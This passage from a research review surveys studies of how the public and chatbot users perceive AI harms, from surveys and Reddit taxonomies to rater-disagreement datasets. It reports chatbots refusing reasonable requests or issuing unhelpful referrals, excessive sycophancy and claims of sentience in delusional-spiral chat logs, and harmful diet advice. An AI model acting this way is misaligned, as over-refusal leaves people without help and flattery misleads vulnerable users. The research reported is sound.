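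The same question would help with Maya's chatbot. A taxonomy would lead the company to consider privacy and dependence if it gave the chatbot a long memory. If the company also asked what would happen without the memory, Maya's father might mention the missed warning signs, and somebody might point out that she could end up talking to Jonas more.

In the end, 83% of participants said developers should build the use they had chosen. Mun and colleagues then examined which ratings were associated with this judgement. They counted "should" as 1 and "should not" as −1, put the ratings on a common scale and ran a regression, which estimates the link between each rating and the judgement while holding the other ratings constant.

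The harm of not developing the use had the strongest link to people's judgement, at 0.27, followed by the benefit of not developing it (−0.20) and the benefit of developing it (0.16). The links for the harms of developing it were weaker (−0.08 for misuse and −0.12 for failure) and could have been due to chance. Weighting the judgement by people's confidence raised the link for the harm of not developing to 0.41 and made both harms of developing statistically significant. Asking only about the harms of AI would therefore have missed the best predictor of what people decided.

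The ranking is uncertain. The standard errors are about 0.07, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.16 may not be real. The questions about not developing a use came just before the final judgement, when the answers were fresh in people's minds, and the final question again mentioned the harms of not developing it. Mun and colleagues accept that order and wording may have affected the answers. The ratings may also reflect a general opinion of AI, since people who like it tend to see its absence as a loss. More than half of those who rejected their chosen use also thought that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants.

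The written answers are more convincing than the regression because they show people weighing the same loss differently. Two participants considered AI that would help with grocery shopping, and both recognized that people would lose some assistance without it. The supporter thought the advantage of not having it would be less reliance on technology, while the opponent thought it would be that people would have to "go outside and interact in society". In general, supporters mainly saw going without AI as a way to avoid its possible harms, while opponents saw advantages in other ways of doing the task.

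Each participant had to resolve the conflict individually, but the survey left it unresolved between participants. They had chosen different uses, so the 83% doesn't measure support for any particular use.

### Why people accept some uses and reject others

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) recruited 197 people through Prolific to judge uses of AI. One hundred of them judged the same five AI systems that would do human jobs. The researchers chose these jobs from US employment data to cover different levels of education. The other 97 judged the same five health tools, which carried different levels of risk under the EU AI Act.

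Participants said whether developers should build each system and whether they themselves would use it. They also gave a reason and described what would change their minds. The researchers published average answers on a scale from −1 to 1, which the table converts to percentages.

| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
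| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Nutrition optimiser | 93% | 85% |
| Healthy food swaps | 90% | 79% |
| Health research summaries | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice | 67% | 62% |

Opinions vary too widely for "public opinion on AI" to be a very useful phrase. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another study that found the same. In it, people favoured AI where it seemed more capable than humans and where personalisation seemed unnecessary. This fits the IT specialist and the teacher well, but it fits the nutrition optimiser less well because its purpose is to give personal advice.

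Mun and colleagues then sorted the written reasons into two types, though the same answer could contain both. Cost-benefit reasoning is based on results, as when one participant supported AI medical advice because it would give more people access to treatment. Rule-based reasoning is based on whether an action is right or wrong in itself, as when one participant called it immoral to have AI try to sell people things.

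Cost-benefit reasoning was more common overall than rule-based reasoning and appeared in over 90% of answers about the IT specialist and the nutrition optimiser. Rule-based reasoning was most common in answers about the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%). In a regression, rule-based reasoning lowered the judgement by 0.46, equivalent to 23 percentage points of support, while cost-benefit reasoning raised it by 0.32.

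The team suggest that people agree more when they reason in the same way, because the two uses with the most cost-benefit reasoning also caused the least disagreement. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Those two uses were also very popular, and people can't disagree much about something that 93% of them support. People mostly gave rule-based reasons when they rejected a use, so a popular use would get few rule-based reasons anyway.

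The distinction still helps in settling disputes. A parent who opposes an AI teacher because children might learn less could change their mind after a good trial, but one who thinks that only a person should teach a child has no reason to care about the trial and might reasonably resent being shown the results as if they answered the objection.

The researchers also looked for five moral foundations, basic moral concerns that some psychologists use to explain why people judge things differently. These were care, fairness, authority, purity and loyalty, but loyalty came up too rarely to analyse. Care, which covers compassion and dislike of others' suffering, appeared in 48% of answers and was used to argue both for and against. One participant supported the lifestyle coach because it might improve people's health, but would oppose it if it harmed even one person. Fairness was more common in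 answers about the benefits interviewer (66%), which some people expected to be less biased than a human. People who mentioned fairness tended to be more favourable to AI.

Participants who were not men were less favourable, by the equivalent of about 15 percentage points. In the job group, people who had experienced a lot of discrimination were less willing to see the systems developed. A single approval figure can therefore hide greater opposition among people who expect to bear more of the harm.

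The conditions people attached to their answers come closest to a way of resolving disagreement. Of the answers, 53% mentioned how well the system worked, 40% how people would use it and 36% its effect on society. For the jobs, people mentioned effects on society slightly more often than performance. One person would accept the benefits interviewer if it only screened applications and did not make decisions. Another would turn against the AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money.

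Some of these conditions are compatible. A school that kept all its teachers and gave them an AI assistant might satisfy people who supported the AI teacher on condition that nobody lost a job, as well as some who opposed it because of job losses. Only 7% of answers gave no condition, but some people may have invented one because the survey asked them to complete a sentence about when they would change their minds.

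The study records what might bring people together but doesn't test whether it does. Participants answered alone and never had to reply to anyone who disagreed. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, an earlier version of the paper, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) suggest that later studies look at how group discussion changes people's judgements.

### Who should do what about a harm

People who foresee a harm may still disagree about how to prevent it. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used GPT-4 to write stories about harm from AI in the news media, set in the United States in 2029, and then to rewrite each story as if the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act applied. In the study, 234 people in the United States rated the severity of the harm in 117 pairs of stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Average severity was 3.66 for the original stories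 and 0.38 lower for the rewritten ones. Severity did not change significantly for harms to education, security or social cohesion.

The weakness of this method is that GPT-4 also determined how well the policy worked in the stories. In one rewritten story, a fake political scandal carries an "AI-generated" label, and news readers all pay attention to the fact-check. The raters judged how bad that ending was, but real readers might ignore the label. GPT-4 also failed to write usable stories about 11 of the 50 harms, including discrimination, so the study has no results for them.

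In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) used some of the same stories to ask people for remedies. They chose ten harms, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction, and ran two surveys in the United States through Prolific. In the first, 40 people each read three stories and suggested four remedies per story. Every suggestion had to name who should act and what they should do.

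The team merged similar answers and removed those that no policy could carry out, which left 228 pairs covering 12 kinds of stakeholder and 41 kinds of action. People most often gave responsibility to government (27%), technology companies (26%) and news publishers (21%). The most common actions were checking facts (12%) and teaching people to judge what they read (9%). For fake news, participants wanted technology companies and publishers to stop people producing it, social media companies to stop it spreading, and government to punish those responsible.

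In the second survey, 86 people scored their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7 and rated its priority as low, medium or high. Average agreement was 5.65, and nearly half the priority ratings were high. Publishers would be responsible for carrying out 36% of the highest-priority proposals and government for only 10%, although the first survey had produced the most suggestions for government. Only one person had suggested that companies should get users' consent before training personalised AI on their data, but that proposal was among the most popular in its category.

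Bans and strict limits on AI received the least support. Some proposals also divided people sharply. Average agreement that employers should not replace human jobs with AI was 5.08, but the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around the average, was 2.23. The researchers treated a standard deviation above 1.5 as a sign of low consensus. A policymaker who saw only the average would think people mildly supported the idea, when some strongly supported it and others strongly opposed it.

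Barnett and colleagues used a language model to turn the results into short fact sheets that tell policymakers which proposals have wide support and which are contested. The fact sheets record disagreement better than a single ranking would, but they don't resolve it. The ratings also left out each proposal's drawbacks. It's easy to agree that publishers should check facts, that schools should teach digital literacy and that companies should label AI content, because agreeing to one doesn't mean giving up another. If participants had had to divide a fixed budget among the proposals, or say what they would lose under each one, as Particip-AI participants do for AI itself, they would probably have disagreed more.

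### What participants know and who they are

One objection to these surveys is that most people know little about AI, and there were gaps in what participants foresaw. In Particip-AI, they rarely mentioned environmental harms or the treatment of people who label data, both of which are on experts' lists. Some of the remedies participants proposed in the 2025 survey were impractical, such as simply hiring more fact-checkers. Barnett and colleagues also warn that government penalties for sharing false information, which some participants wanted, could let the party in power censor its opponents.

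Kieslich and colleagues reply that the imagined futures may be unrealistic but the hopes and fears are real, and that they tell researchers where to look first. Participants also add detail to the experts' lists. Mun and colleagues found more about distrust of institutions, for example, such as patients losing faith in doctors after an AI makes mistakes. (Solaiman and colleagues' list already had a category for trust, so this was more of an elaboration than a discovery.)

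The objection is strong when researchers use the answers as forecasts. Someone who has never heard of an attack on an AI system can't say how likely one is. The objection is much weaker when the answers express values. Maya doesn't need to know how a language model works to say that she would hate her father to read her conversations.

More knowledge would not necessarily produce agreement either, since people may be well informed about AI in different ways. In the 2025 study of ten uses, Mun and colleagues found that people who often used generative AI were more favourable to it, while those who understood more about AI ethics were less favourable.

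The samples are a more serious problem. Nearly all these results come from English-speaking adults in the United States who take paid online surveys. People with poor internet access or few digital skills are largely missing. Maya, at sixteen, would have been too young to take part in Particip-AI, and her classmate Jonas probably would have been as well.

Diverse samples also differ from representative ones. Particip-AI recruited equal numbers from each ethnic category, so it included more people from minority groups than a random sample of the same size would have. But White participants made up only 30% of the sample, far below their share of the US population, so the 83% in favour is not an estimate of US public opinion. The 2025 survey of remedies did not balance its sample, and each proposal received only about 16 ratings on average.

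A small sample can be good at finding harms but less good at measuring how many people worry about them. If 3% of people would think of a particular harm, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 106 randomly chosen people will mention it. The same sample would give only a rough idea of whether 3% or 6% of the public shares the worry. An online survey of any size will also miss a harm that only people who don't use the internet would think of.

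### How researchers change the answers

Participants write in their own words, but most readers see only the researchers' categories. In Particip-AI, three researchers developed categories by reading about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. Agreement between GPT-4 and the researchers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the question. It was lowest for the benefits of developing AI, so the exact percentages for that question are the least reliable.

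The two versions of the 2025 study of ten uses show how much the choice of classification model can matter. Both analyse the same answers from 197 people, but Mun and colleagues classified them with one OpenAI model for the earlier version and another for the published version. The earlier version found concern for fairness in 62% of answers about the AI lawyer, and the published version in 41%. Respect for authority had no clear link with people's judgements in the earlier version, but a significant negative one in the published version. The results for the two types of reasoning barely changed, which makes them more credible than the results for moral foundations.

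Researchers also decide what counts as a useful answer. Barnett and colleagues chose their ten harms partly by severity, and then an expert on the team replaced three with harms that policy seemed more likely to address. They removed suggestions that families talk about the news together, because a government could not easily make that a policy. They turned some suggestions about friends and family into proposals for local communities, and those proposals later received some of the lowest priority ratings. Participants might have rated the original suggestions more highly, since asking a friend for help is different from attending a community event about responsible AI.

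Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can compare hundreds of written answers without grouping them, and a policymaker will not read 106 short stories. But researchers can make the grouping easier to check. Particip-AI published all the participants' responses, so anyone who doubts the categories can sort the answers again. Researchers could also show participants the categories and ask whether their answers are in the right place. Particip-AI put the answer about help with the family's meals under "everyday life assistance", but the person who wrote it might say the main point was to have less to worry about.

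## Learning about harms from users' own experience

In a survey reported in *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025), one person with an eating disorder said that a chatbot had given them diet plans and calorie figures, and that following its advice led to self-harm. Someone imagining an AI meal planner may think mainly of the time it would save and overlook this risk. Unlike a forecast, this account describes something that happened, including the circumstances that made ordinary diet advice dangerous.

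Chandra and colleagues argue that taxonomies based on published research favour well-documented risks and treat psychological harm as a small part of a longer list. Users can also notice harm from features that developers consider precautions. When one participant asked how enslaved Black women had been treated, the chatbot flagged the question as abuse of the platform. The participant took this to mean that the women's history deserved less attention.

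Research based on users' experience is limited because people can describe only the effects they have noticed in systems that already exist. A company may also have replaced the system by the time the research comes out.

### What chatbot users reported

Between July and September 2024, Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 people, nearly all of them through UserTesting, a website that pays people to comment on products. Participants had to have suffered a negative psychological effect from using a chatbot and had some experience of mental health problems. They described what they were doing, what the chatbot did, how it affected them and for how long.

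After removing unusable answers, the team had 290 incidents from 279 people. About 70% involved ChatGPT. In about half of the incidents, the effect interfered with the person's daily life. That proportion does not show how common such effects are among chatbot users in general, because the survey included only people who had a harm to report.

The researchers grouped the answers into three lists.

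| List | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | 19 | Made a harmful suggestion; agreed too readily; refused to help; sounded like a machine; sounded like a person |
| How it affected the user | 21 | Emotional attachment; loss of trust; social withdrawal; worse mental health; feeling that one's individuality was ignored |
| The user's context | 15 | Income; past trauma; current mood; expectations of AI; reason for using it |

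These lists come only partly from the users. Participants first wrote in their own words, but were then asked to choose from preset options such as "gaslighting" and "dehumanization". Someone who had only found a chatbot stubborn might have picked "gaslighting" because it was one of the options.

Seven members of an advisory board on technology and mental health then took part in three one-hour workshops. They reviewed the lists, chose the combinations of behaviour and impact that worried them most, and worked through a branching story about Alex, a man with anxiety and post-traumatic stress. At each branch they marked what the chatbot should never do and what it or Alex could do differently.

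### When a referral helps and when it hurts

Chandra and colleagues list the contexts because the same behaviour can affect people differently. They illustrate this with two fictional characters based on the survey answers. John, upset after an argument with his sister, asks how to calm down. The chatbot advises him to let his anger out, and he stops trusting it. Leah, who is stressed and unhappy with her body, gets advice to restrict her diet and exercise for hours, which makes her condition worse.

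Both characters suffer a harm on the list, but it is debatable whether John's should count, since he has stopped trusting a bad adviser. The taxonomy lists relying too much on AI as a harm, along with losing trust in it or taking a break from it. One participant regretted confiding in a chatbot and realised that they should be turning to other people. The taxonomy classifies this as "regret over technology use", although the participant's friends might have welcomed the realisation.

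The conflict is clearer when a chatbot refuses to help. One participant, who was trying to control their drinking after therapy, asked a chatbot for help, and it directed them to a suicide hotline. In the taxonomy's terms, the behaviour is "denial of service". The context includes withdrawal symptoms and the time of day, because night-time was a trigger for their drinking. The impact is "loss of individuality", since the participant felt unrecognised and foolish for asking. Another participant's chatbot kept recommending therapy they couldn't afford.

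Suppose someone with a good doctor asks whether to double a dose of medication. The same behaviour, declining to answer and referring them to a professional, could prevent a serious mistake. One workshop member wanted chatbots to refuse all medical questions for this sort of reason. But that rule would require the response that made a survey participant with anxiety feel worse, when a chatbot wouldn't answer a question about their medication.

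The survey asked only about bad experiences, so it is poorly suited to finding referrals that worked. In one branch of Alex's story, the chatbot recommends professional help that he can't afford, and he despairs and finally calls a hotline. The researchers present this branch as a harm, but a company's safety team might consider the call a success.

The workshop members suggested that chatbots ask questions before offering solutions, explain their limits and direct people to services they can actually use. These changes would probably have helped the person who was trying not to drink, but they would not settle what a chatbot should do when no suitable service is available. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that answering may cause harm and that refusing may add to the stigma and barriers people already face. They leave the choice to further research.

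Tone causes a similar problem. One participant found ChatGPT too "robotic" to help with anxiety. Another felt as if they were talking to a friend, then became uneasy about their attachment to it. Warmer replies might help the first participant but make things worse for the second.

### Building a taxonomy from Reddit

Surveys reach only the people researchers recruit, and the questions can steer the answers. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead used Reddit posts that no researcher had asked for. Most of the team work at Google, and they used the company's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite language model to sort the posts.

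The researchers first labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write instructions for recognising a post about AI harm. Gemini applied the instructions to a sample of posts from all of Reddit's active forums in May and June 2026. They picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts and improved the instructions using another 310 hand-labelled posts. They then collected 5.7 million posts made in those forums from January 2025 to June 2026, and Gemini classed about 575,000 of them as describing AI harm. Worries about hypothetical harms counted only if the poster was clearly distressed.

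This way of choosing forums may have exaggerated the growth that Rowe and colleagues report over the 18 months, because a forum was more likely to make the list if complaints there had recently increased than if they had died down.

To build the taxonomy, Gemini summarised each post and extracted about five short concepts from it, such as "API token leaks". It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, then repeated the process, which left 43,000 concepts. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The team told it how many subcategories each category could have, but didn't give it an existing taxonomy to start from.

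Expert ideas could still have influenced the results. The summaries drew on labels that the team had based partly on existing incident databases, and Gemini's training data probably included many published taxonomies. The method also favours common complaints, since the final step excluded more than half of the merged concepts for being too rare.

The largest category, user frustration, applied to 45% of the posts. Many of these were routine complaints about annoyances such as paywalls and slow software, which Rowe and colleagues consider a low priority for policymakers. False or inaccurate output came next at 16%, then psychological distress at 14%. Computing for the whole project cost about $3,500, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat it often.

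### What the Reddit list adds and misses

Two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains and judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. The missing ones were concentrated power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. In one partial match, the taxonomy includes cyberattacks but not weapons development.

These gaps exist because more than 70% of the posts described harm to the author, and few people can trace environmental damage or a shift in political power to a particular AI product. Some posts did mention the missing subjects, but too few to justify a separate heading.

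At least one of the 13 full matches seems generous. The Reddit taxonomy has no heading for profanity or inflammatory political speech, so the researchers matched MIT's toxic content category to headings such as self-harm, deepfakes and biased recommendations.

In the other direction, Rowe and colleagues found several harms that the MIT categories don't separately identify:

- unfair pay and penalties from the algorithms that manage delivery drivers and other gig workers
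- companies using customers' data to train AI without proper consent
- extra work for employees when managers adopt AI tools too early
- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion

Grief accounts for about 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total. The number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. This timing is better evidence than any single post that the model changes caused the grief, because so many people would otherwise be unlikely to start grieving in the same weeks. The reaction was also visible in posts within days, while expert taxonomies can take months or years to revise.

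Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in the expert taxonomies they reviewed. Chandra and colleagues' taxonomy comes close, but it lists attachment to a chatbot as the harm, whereas the people posting on Reddit were harmed by losing the chatbot.

### How accurate the sorting was

Rowe and colleagues had two researchers check samples from each stage. They tested the first filter by examining 50 posts that Gemini had classed as harm and 50 that it had rejected. They reported a precision of 70%, meaning that 70% of the accepted posts were about AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in the dataset. The team expected later sorting to remove such posts, but only about 22,000 ended up under "other".

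They also reported a recall of 97%, meaning that the filter found 97% of the real harm posts. That figure holds only for the test sample, which had equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. The percentages imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was wrongly rejected. Gemini rejected about 5.2 million posts in the full collection, so the same error rate would mean roughly 100,000 missed posts and a recall of about 80%. These estimates are rough because they depend on a single post.

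Later stages had better results. Of 100 summaries, 93 were factually accurate and 96 included the main harm. For the final categories, the researchers checked 129 labels on 60 posts and judged 89% correct, although they had agreed only 72% of the time before discussing their differences.

This is accurate enough to find posts worth reading and to notice a sudden rise, since the error rate is unlikely to jump in the same week as a product change, but it is less convincing for comparing categories of similar size. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether human researchers would derive the same categories from these posts.

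### Who is missing from the reports

Both studies depend on people who chose to describe a bad experience, mostly in English. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A few active people can also make a group look larger than it is. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that 1,482 English posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o came from only 381 accounts. Speakers of other languages grieved too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the change.

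People in the most serious trouble may be unable to report it. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Those who knew the user mentioned social isolation more often, by 54 percentage points. They also more often described a loss of insight, meaning the user could not recognise that something was wrong. All four reports of a death by suicide came from this group.

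Maya's father could submit a report like this about her, but that wouldn't make his account the correct one. Morrin and colleagues, who could not verify any diagnosis, note that second-hand reports may also reflect more severe cases.

Jonas would still be missing from both the survey and the Reddit posts. Chandra and colleagues surveyed only people who had used a chatbot themselves. Some of the Reddit posts come from people affected by somebody else's use of AI, such as patients whose doctors use it to take notes and women targeted with fake sexual images, but Jonas couldn't write such a post because he doesn't know what happened to him.

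Self-reports are also weak evidence of cause. One of Chandra and colleagues' participants said that a chatbot's poor help with a CV had triggered a depressive episode, but the participant was looking for work at the time, which can itself be depressing.

Conversation records can at least show what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations also tended to continue longer after either side expressed affection. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may talk longer and invite more affection. The study can't separate these explanations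 because it had no comparison group of unharmed users.

### When some users want what has hurt others

The dispute over GPT-4o shows how hard it is to act on users' experience when their experiences differ. In the posts Lai studied, one person credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. Others objected mainly to losing the choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

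Most of the harms with dates in Morrin and colleagues' reports began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The timing may be a coincidence, since chatbot use was growing anyway, and the reports don't establish which model each person was using. Moore and colleagues note that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November, with allegations including dependency, delusions and suicide.

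Some people saw the campaign itself as a warning sign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. That could be true of some users, but it also makes it easy to dismiss anyone who misses a product that helped them.

Counting complaints doesn't show which harms matter most. The Reddit dataset has 24,513 posts about excessive censorship and 5,393 about severe mental health crises and AI responses that encouraged self-harm. A company that went by these totals would loosen its filters. But people who have died can't post, and one death matters more than a great many blocked requests. Calling the censorship excessive also assumes that the blocked requests were harmless, and Gemini usually had only the poster's account to go on.

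Some measures would help whichever side prevailed. Rowe and colleagues suggest that companies give notice before withdrawing a companion, phase it out gradually and let people export their conversations. These steps could make the loss easier to bear, but they don't resolve whether the company should withdraw the companion.

Letting users choose the older model would satisfy many of the campaigners, but it would do less to protect people who can't judge the risk. Loss of insight appears in about 40% of Morrin and colleagues' reports, and someone in that state might well choose the chatbot that agrees with them. A company could restrict the model for users who show signs of a crisis, but it would have to monitor private conversations to find them, and surveillance is another harm that people on Reddit complain about.

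## How much people disagree about what is harmful

When some users miss an old model that harmed others, the company that made it needs to know how common such conflicts are. If people disagreed about only a few kinds of harm, one set of rules would suit almost everyone, and the company could treat those disputes as exceptions. The more kinds they disagreed about, the more a single set of rules would impose some people's values on the rest, and the stronger the case would be for letting users set their own.

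Researchers can study how much people disagree about what is harmful by asking many people to rate the same material. The results depend heavily on which material they choose, whom they ask and whether the answers reflect settled opinions.

### Three earlier collections of ratings

Safety tests have usually had only three to five raters per conversation, too few to tell a minority view from a mistake. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many more ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one set of 350 conversations, they used ratings from 104 people in the United States, each of whom judged every conversation. A larger set of 990 conversations had raters in both the United States and India.

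In the smaller set, the majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts were company staff who define the rating guidelines, and the questions covered matters such as promoting a brand, so some of the gap may reflect knowledge of company policy more than different values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that it will take more work to separate sincere disagreement from careless ratings and badly designed questions.

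For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and rated the answers. No model satisfied a majority. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. This is weaker evidence of conflict than it sounds, because chance alone would give 25%, and someone who prefers one answer may also be happy with another.

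In the survey they took beforehand, participants disagreed even about how important it was for a model to reflect their values. The average rating was 54 out of 100, and the answers varied widely. By comparison, the average ratings for the importance of being factual, fluent and helpful were all between 86 and 89.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They gave priority to those that had most evenly divided earlier annotators. Their 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 people rated each image. Agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect.

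The differences between groups were real but small. If a Black rater and a White rater looked at the same picture, the Black rater had about a 57% chance of finding it more harmful, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the figure was 55%. Both figures moved closer to 50% when raters judged how harmful other people would find the picture, perhaps because everyone was then guessing at the same thing.

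Even small differences can change a safety decision. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five people and found that Black, Latinx and South Asian panels would each probably flag for bias 24 to 28 pictures that everyone else would pass. That is about one in 17 of the 450 pictures chosen to test for bias.

### A test made of borderline requests

The most detailed evidence on text comes from *PLURIHARMS*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). (This is a different Li from the one who led the study of 499 incidents.) They argue that safety tests contain too many obvious cases and too few borderline ones, where systems are most likely to fail, so they looked for requests that people would disagree about.

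The researchers began with 5,692 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark based on laws and company policies, and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. For a prompt about guns, the mildest version is a question about the legal steps to buy one, the middle version is about whether private sales with "no questions asked" are really untraceable, and the worst is a request for a guide to smuggling. From the resulting 62,612 prompts, an algorithm picked 150 that covered a range of harms and values. The researchers set it to aim for 64% from the three middle levels and only 2% from the two extremes.

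One hundred people in the United States then each rated all 150 prompts, which gave 15,000 ratings. They imagined that an AI assistant had answered each request helpfully and accurately, and rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. Two examples fixed the ends of the scale, with asking about today's weather in Seattle at 0 and asking how to traffic children at 100. For everything in between, the raters followed their own values.

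One of the prompts that divided raters most asks which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. A nurse might need to know this, and someone in crisis might misuse it, so a rater's answer could depend on who they imagined was asking.

As a check, the team also included three clearly harmful prompts, which averaged 92, and three clearly harmless ones, which averaged 7. So people who disagreed about the middle of the scale could still tell clearly harmful prompts from clearly harmless ones.

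Because of how the team chose the prompts, the ratings can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. If 2% of chatbot requests were borderline, people could disagree about every prompt in PluriHarms and still agree about the other 98% of requests. The disagreement would still matter, because a service with 100 million requests a day would have to handle two million disputed ones.

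### What explains the ratings

Li and colleagues used regression to find out which facts were associated with higher or lower ratings. Each result is the share of the variation in ratings that a set of facts accounts for, from 0% if the facts don't help predict the ratings to 100% if they predict every rating exactly.

| Facts used in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm and the values involved | 27% |
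| Traits of the rater, such as age, politics and moral outlook | 2% |
| Traits of the rater, plus combinations of those traits | 7% |

Raters gave higher scores to prompts that involved immediate dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime. They tended to give lower scores to prompts that involved psychological or social harm, other things being equal. If people judge real products the same way, a slow harm such as Maya's growing attachment to her chatbot will probably worry them less than a sudden one.

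People who used social media more often or had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Some traits mattered more in combination. For instance, political differences were larger among people who had experienced more online abuse.

The 2% is compatible with wide disagreement, because traits on their own can explain only why some people give higher ratings overall than others. Suppose Ana rates a request about guns at 80 and one about drugs at 20, and Ben does the opposite. Both average 50, so this kind of regression would have no difference between them to explain, although they are 60 points apart on each request.

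The team also tested whether certain traits affected ratings of certain prompts, which could detect a difference like Ana and Ben's. They found some small effects. Race and politics, for example, were linked to how strongly people reacted to harm to children. But even with prompts, traits and their combinations included, the regression explained only about 30% of the variation in ratings.

Disagreement about values accounts for only part of the other 70%. Another part comes from details of the prompts that the team's features missed. Using a language model's internal representation of the text instead, the team could explain 39%. The rest includes beliefs that nobody asked about, different ways of using a 100-point scale, and lapses of attention during a task that typically took over an hour.

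The percentages also depend on the choice of prompts. Suppose differences between prompts contribute 300 units of variation and differences between people rating the same prompt contribute 700, so prompts account for 30% of the total. Adding many obviously safe and obviously dangerous prompts might raise the prompts' contribution to 2,100 units and their share to 75%, even if no rater changed their mind. Similarly, a more varied group of raters could raise the share that raters' traits explain.

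The regressions support a narrower conclusion, that an American's age, gender and politics are poor predictors of how they will rate a borderline request. Most of the disagreement is between people who share these traits, so a company could average the ratings of a balanced panel and still miss most of it.

### Ratings from other countries

All the PluriHarms raters lived in the United States and worked in English. Evidence from elsewhere is harder to find. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets, including DICES, PRISM and DIVE, that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

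The team sorted raters into cultural zones using a map based on the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after the team accounted for demographics. But accounting for zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5% on average, so raters from the same zone still disagreed a great deal.

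Saakyan and colleagues then divided the map into quarters and looked for items that only one quarter would probably consider unsafe. These made up about 10% of most datasets. In one, an angry commenter asked how many more decades the Catholic Church would take to "wise up". Among raters from countries that value self-expression, all five from traditional countries found the comment offensive, and none of the eight from secular countries did.

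Any safety test that left out the second group would have passed this comment. The team describe their figures as a rough estimate. The 10% falls to about 3% if they require stronger evidence that only one quarter objects, but the count also leaves out items that split the quarters two against two, which are cultural disagreements too.

Language models couldn't reliably replace the missing raters. The team tested four, including small models from Google and OpenAI. On the dataset that covered all four quarters, none did consistently better than answering "unsafe" every time. Models the team trained on the ratings were more useful for identifying items that needed a wider range of human raters.

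Other researchers build tests for particular countries. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two annotators per country checked whether each harm was a real concern there and whether each request was harmful. The team dropped any item that either annotator rejected on these grounds. This makes the tests cleaner but removes evidence of disagreement within a country. Agreement between two people that a request is harmful doesn't show what a religious minority or a younger generation there would think.

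### Disagreement or no settled opinion

Two people can give different ratings without having different values, because one or both may have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a long line of survey research to this problem. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training models on people's ratings.) In a well-known 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked almost random, apparently answering only because someone had asked.

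People may also understand the question differently. In PluriHarms, one rater might judge how bad the consequences of an answer would be, while another judges how suspicious the request sounds. Their ratings would then differ even if both raters were consistent and shared the same values.

Ghafouri and colleagues re-examined PRISM and PluriHarms without the annotators whose ratings were least consistent. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Purely random inconsistency should have mostly cancelled out, so these annotators seem to have leaned in a particular direction.

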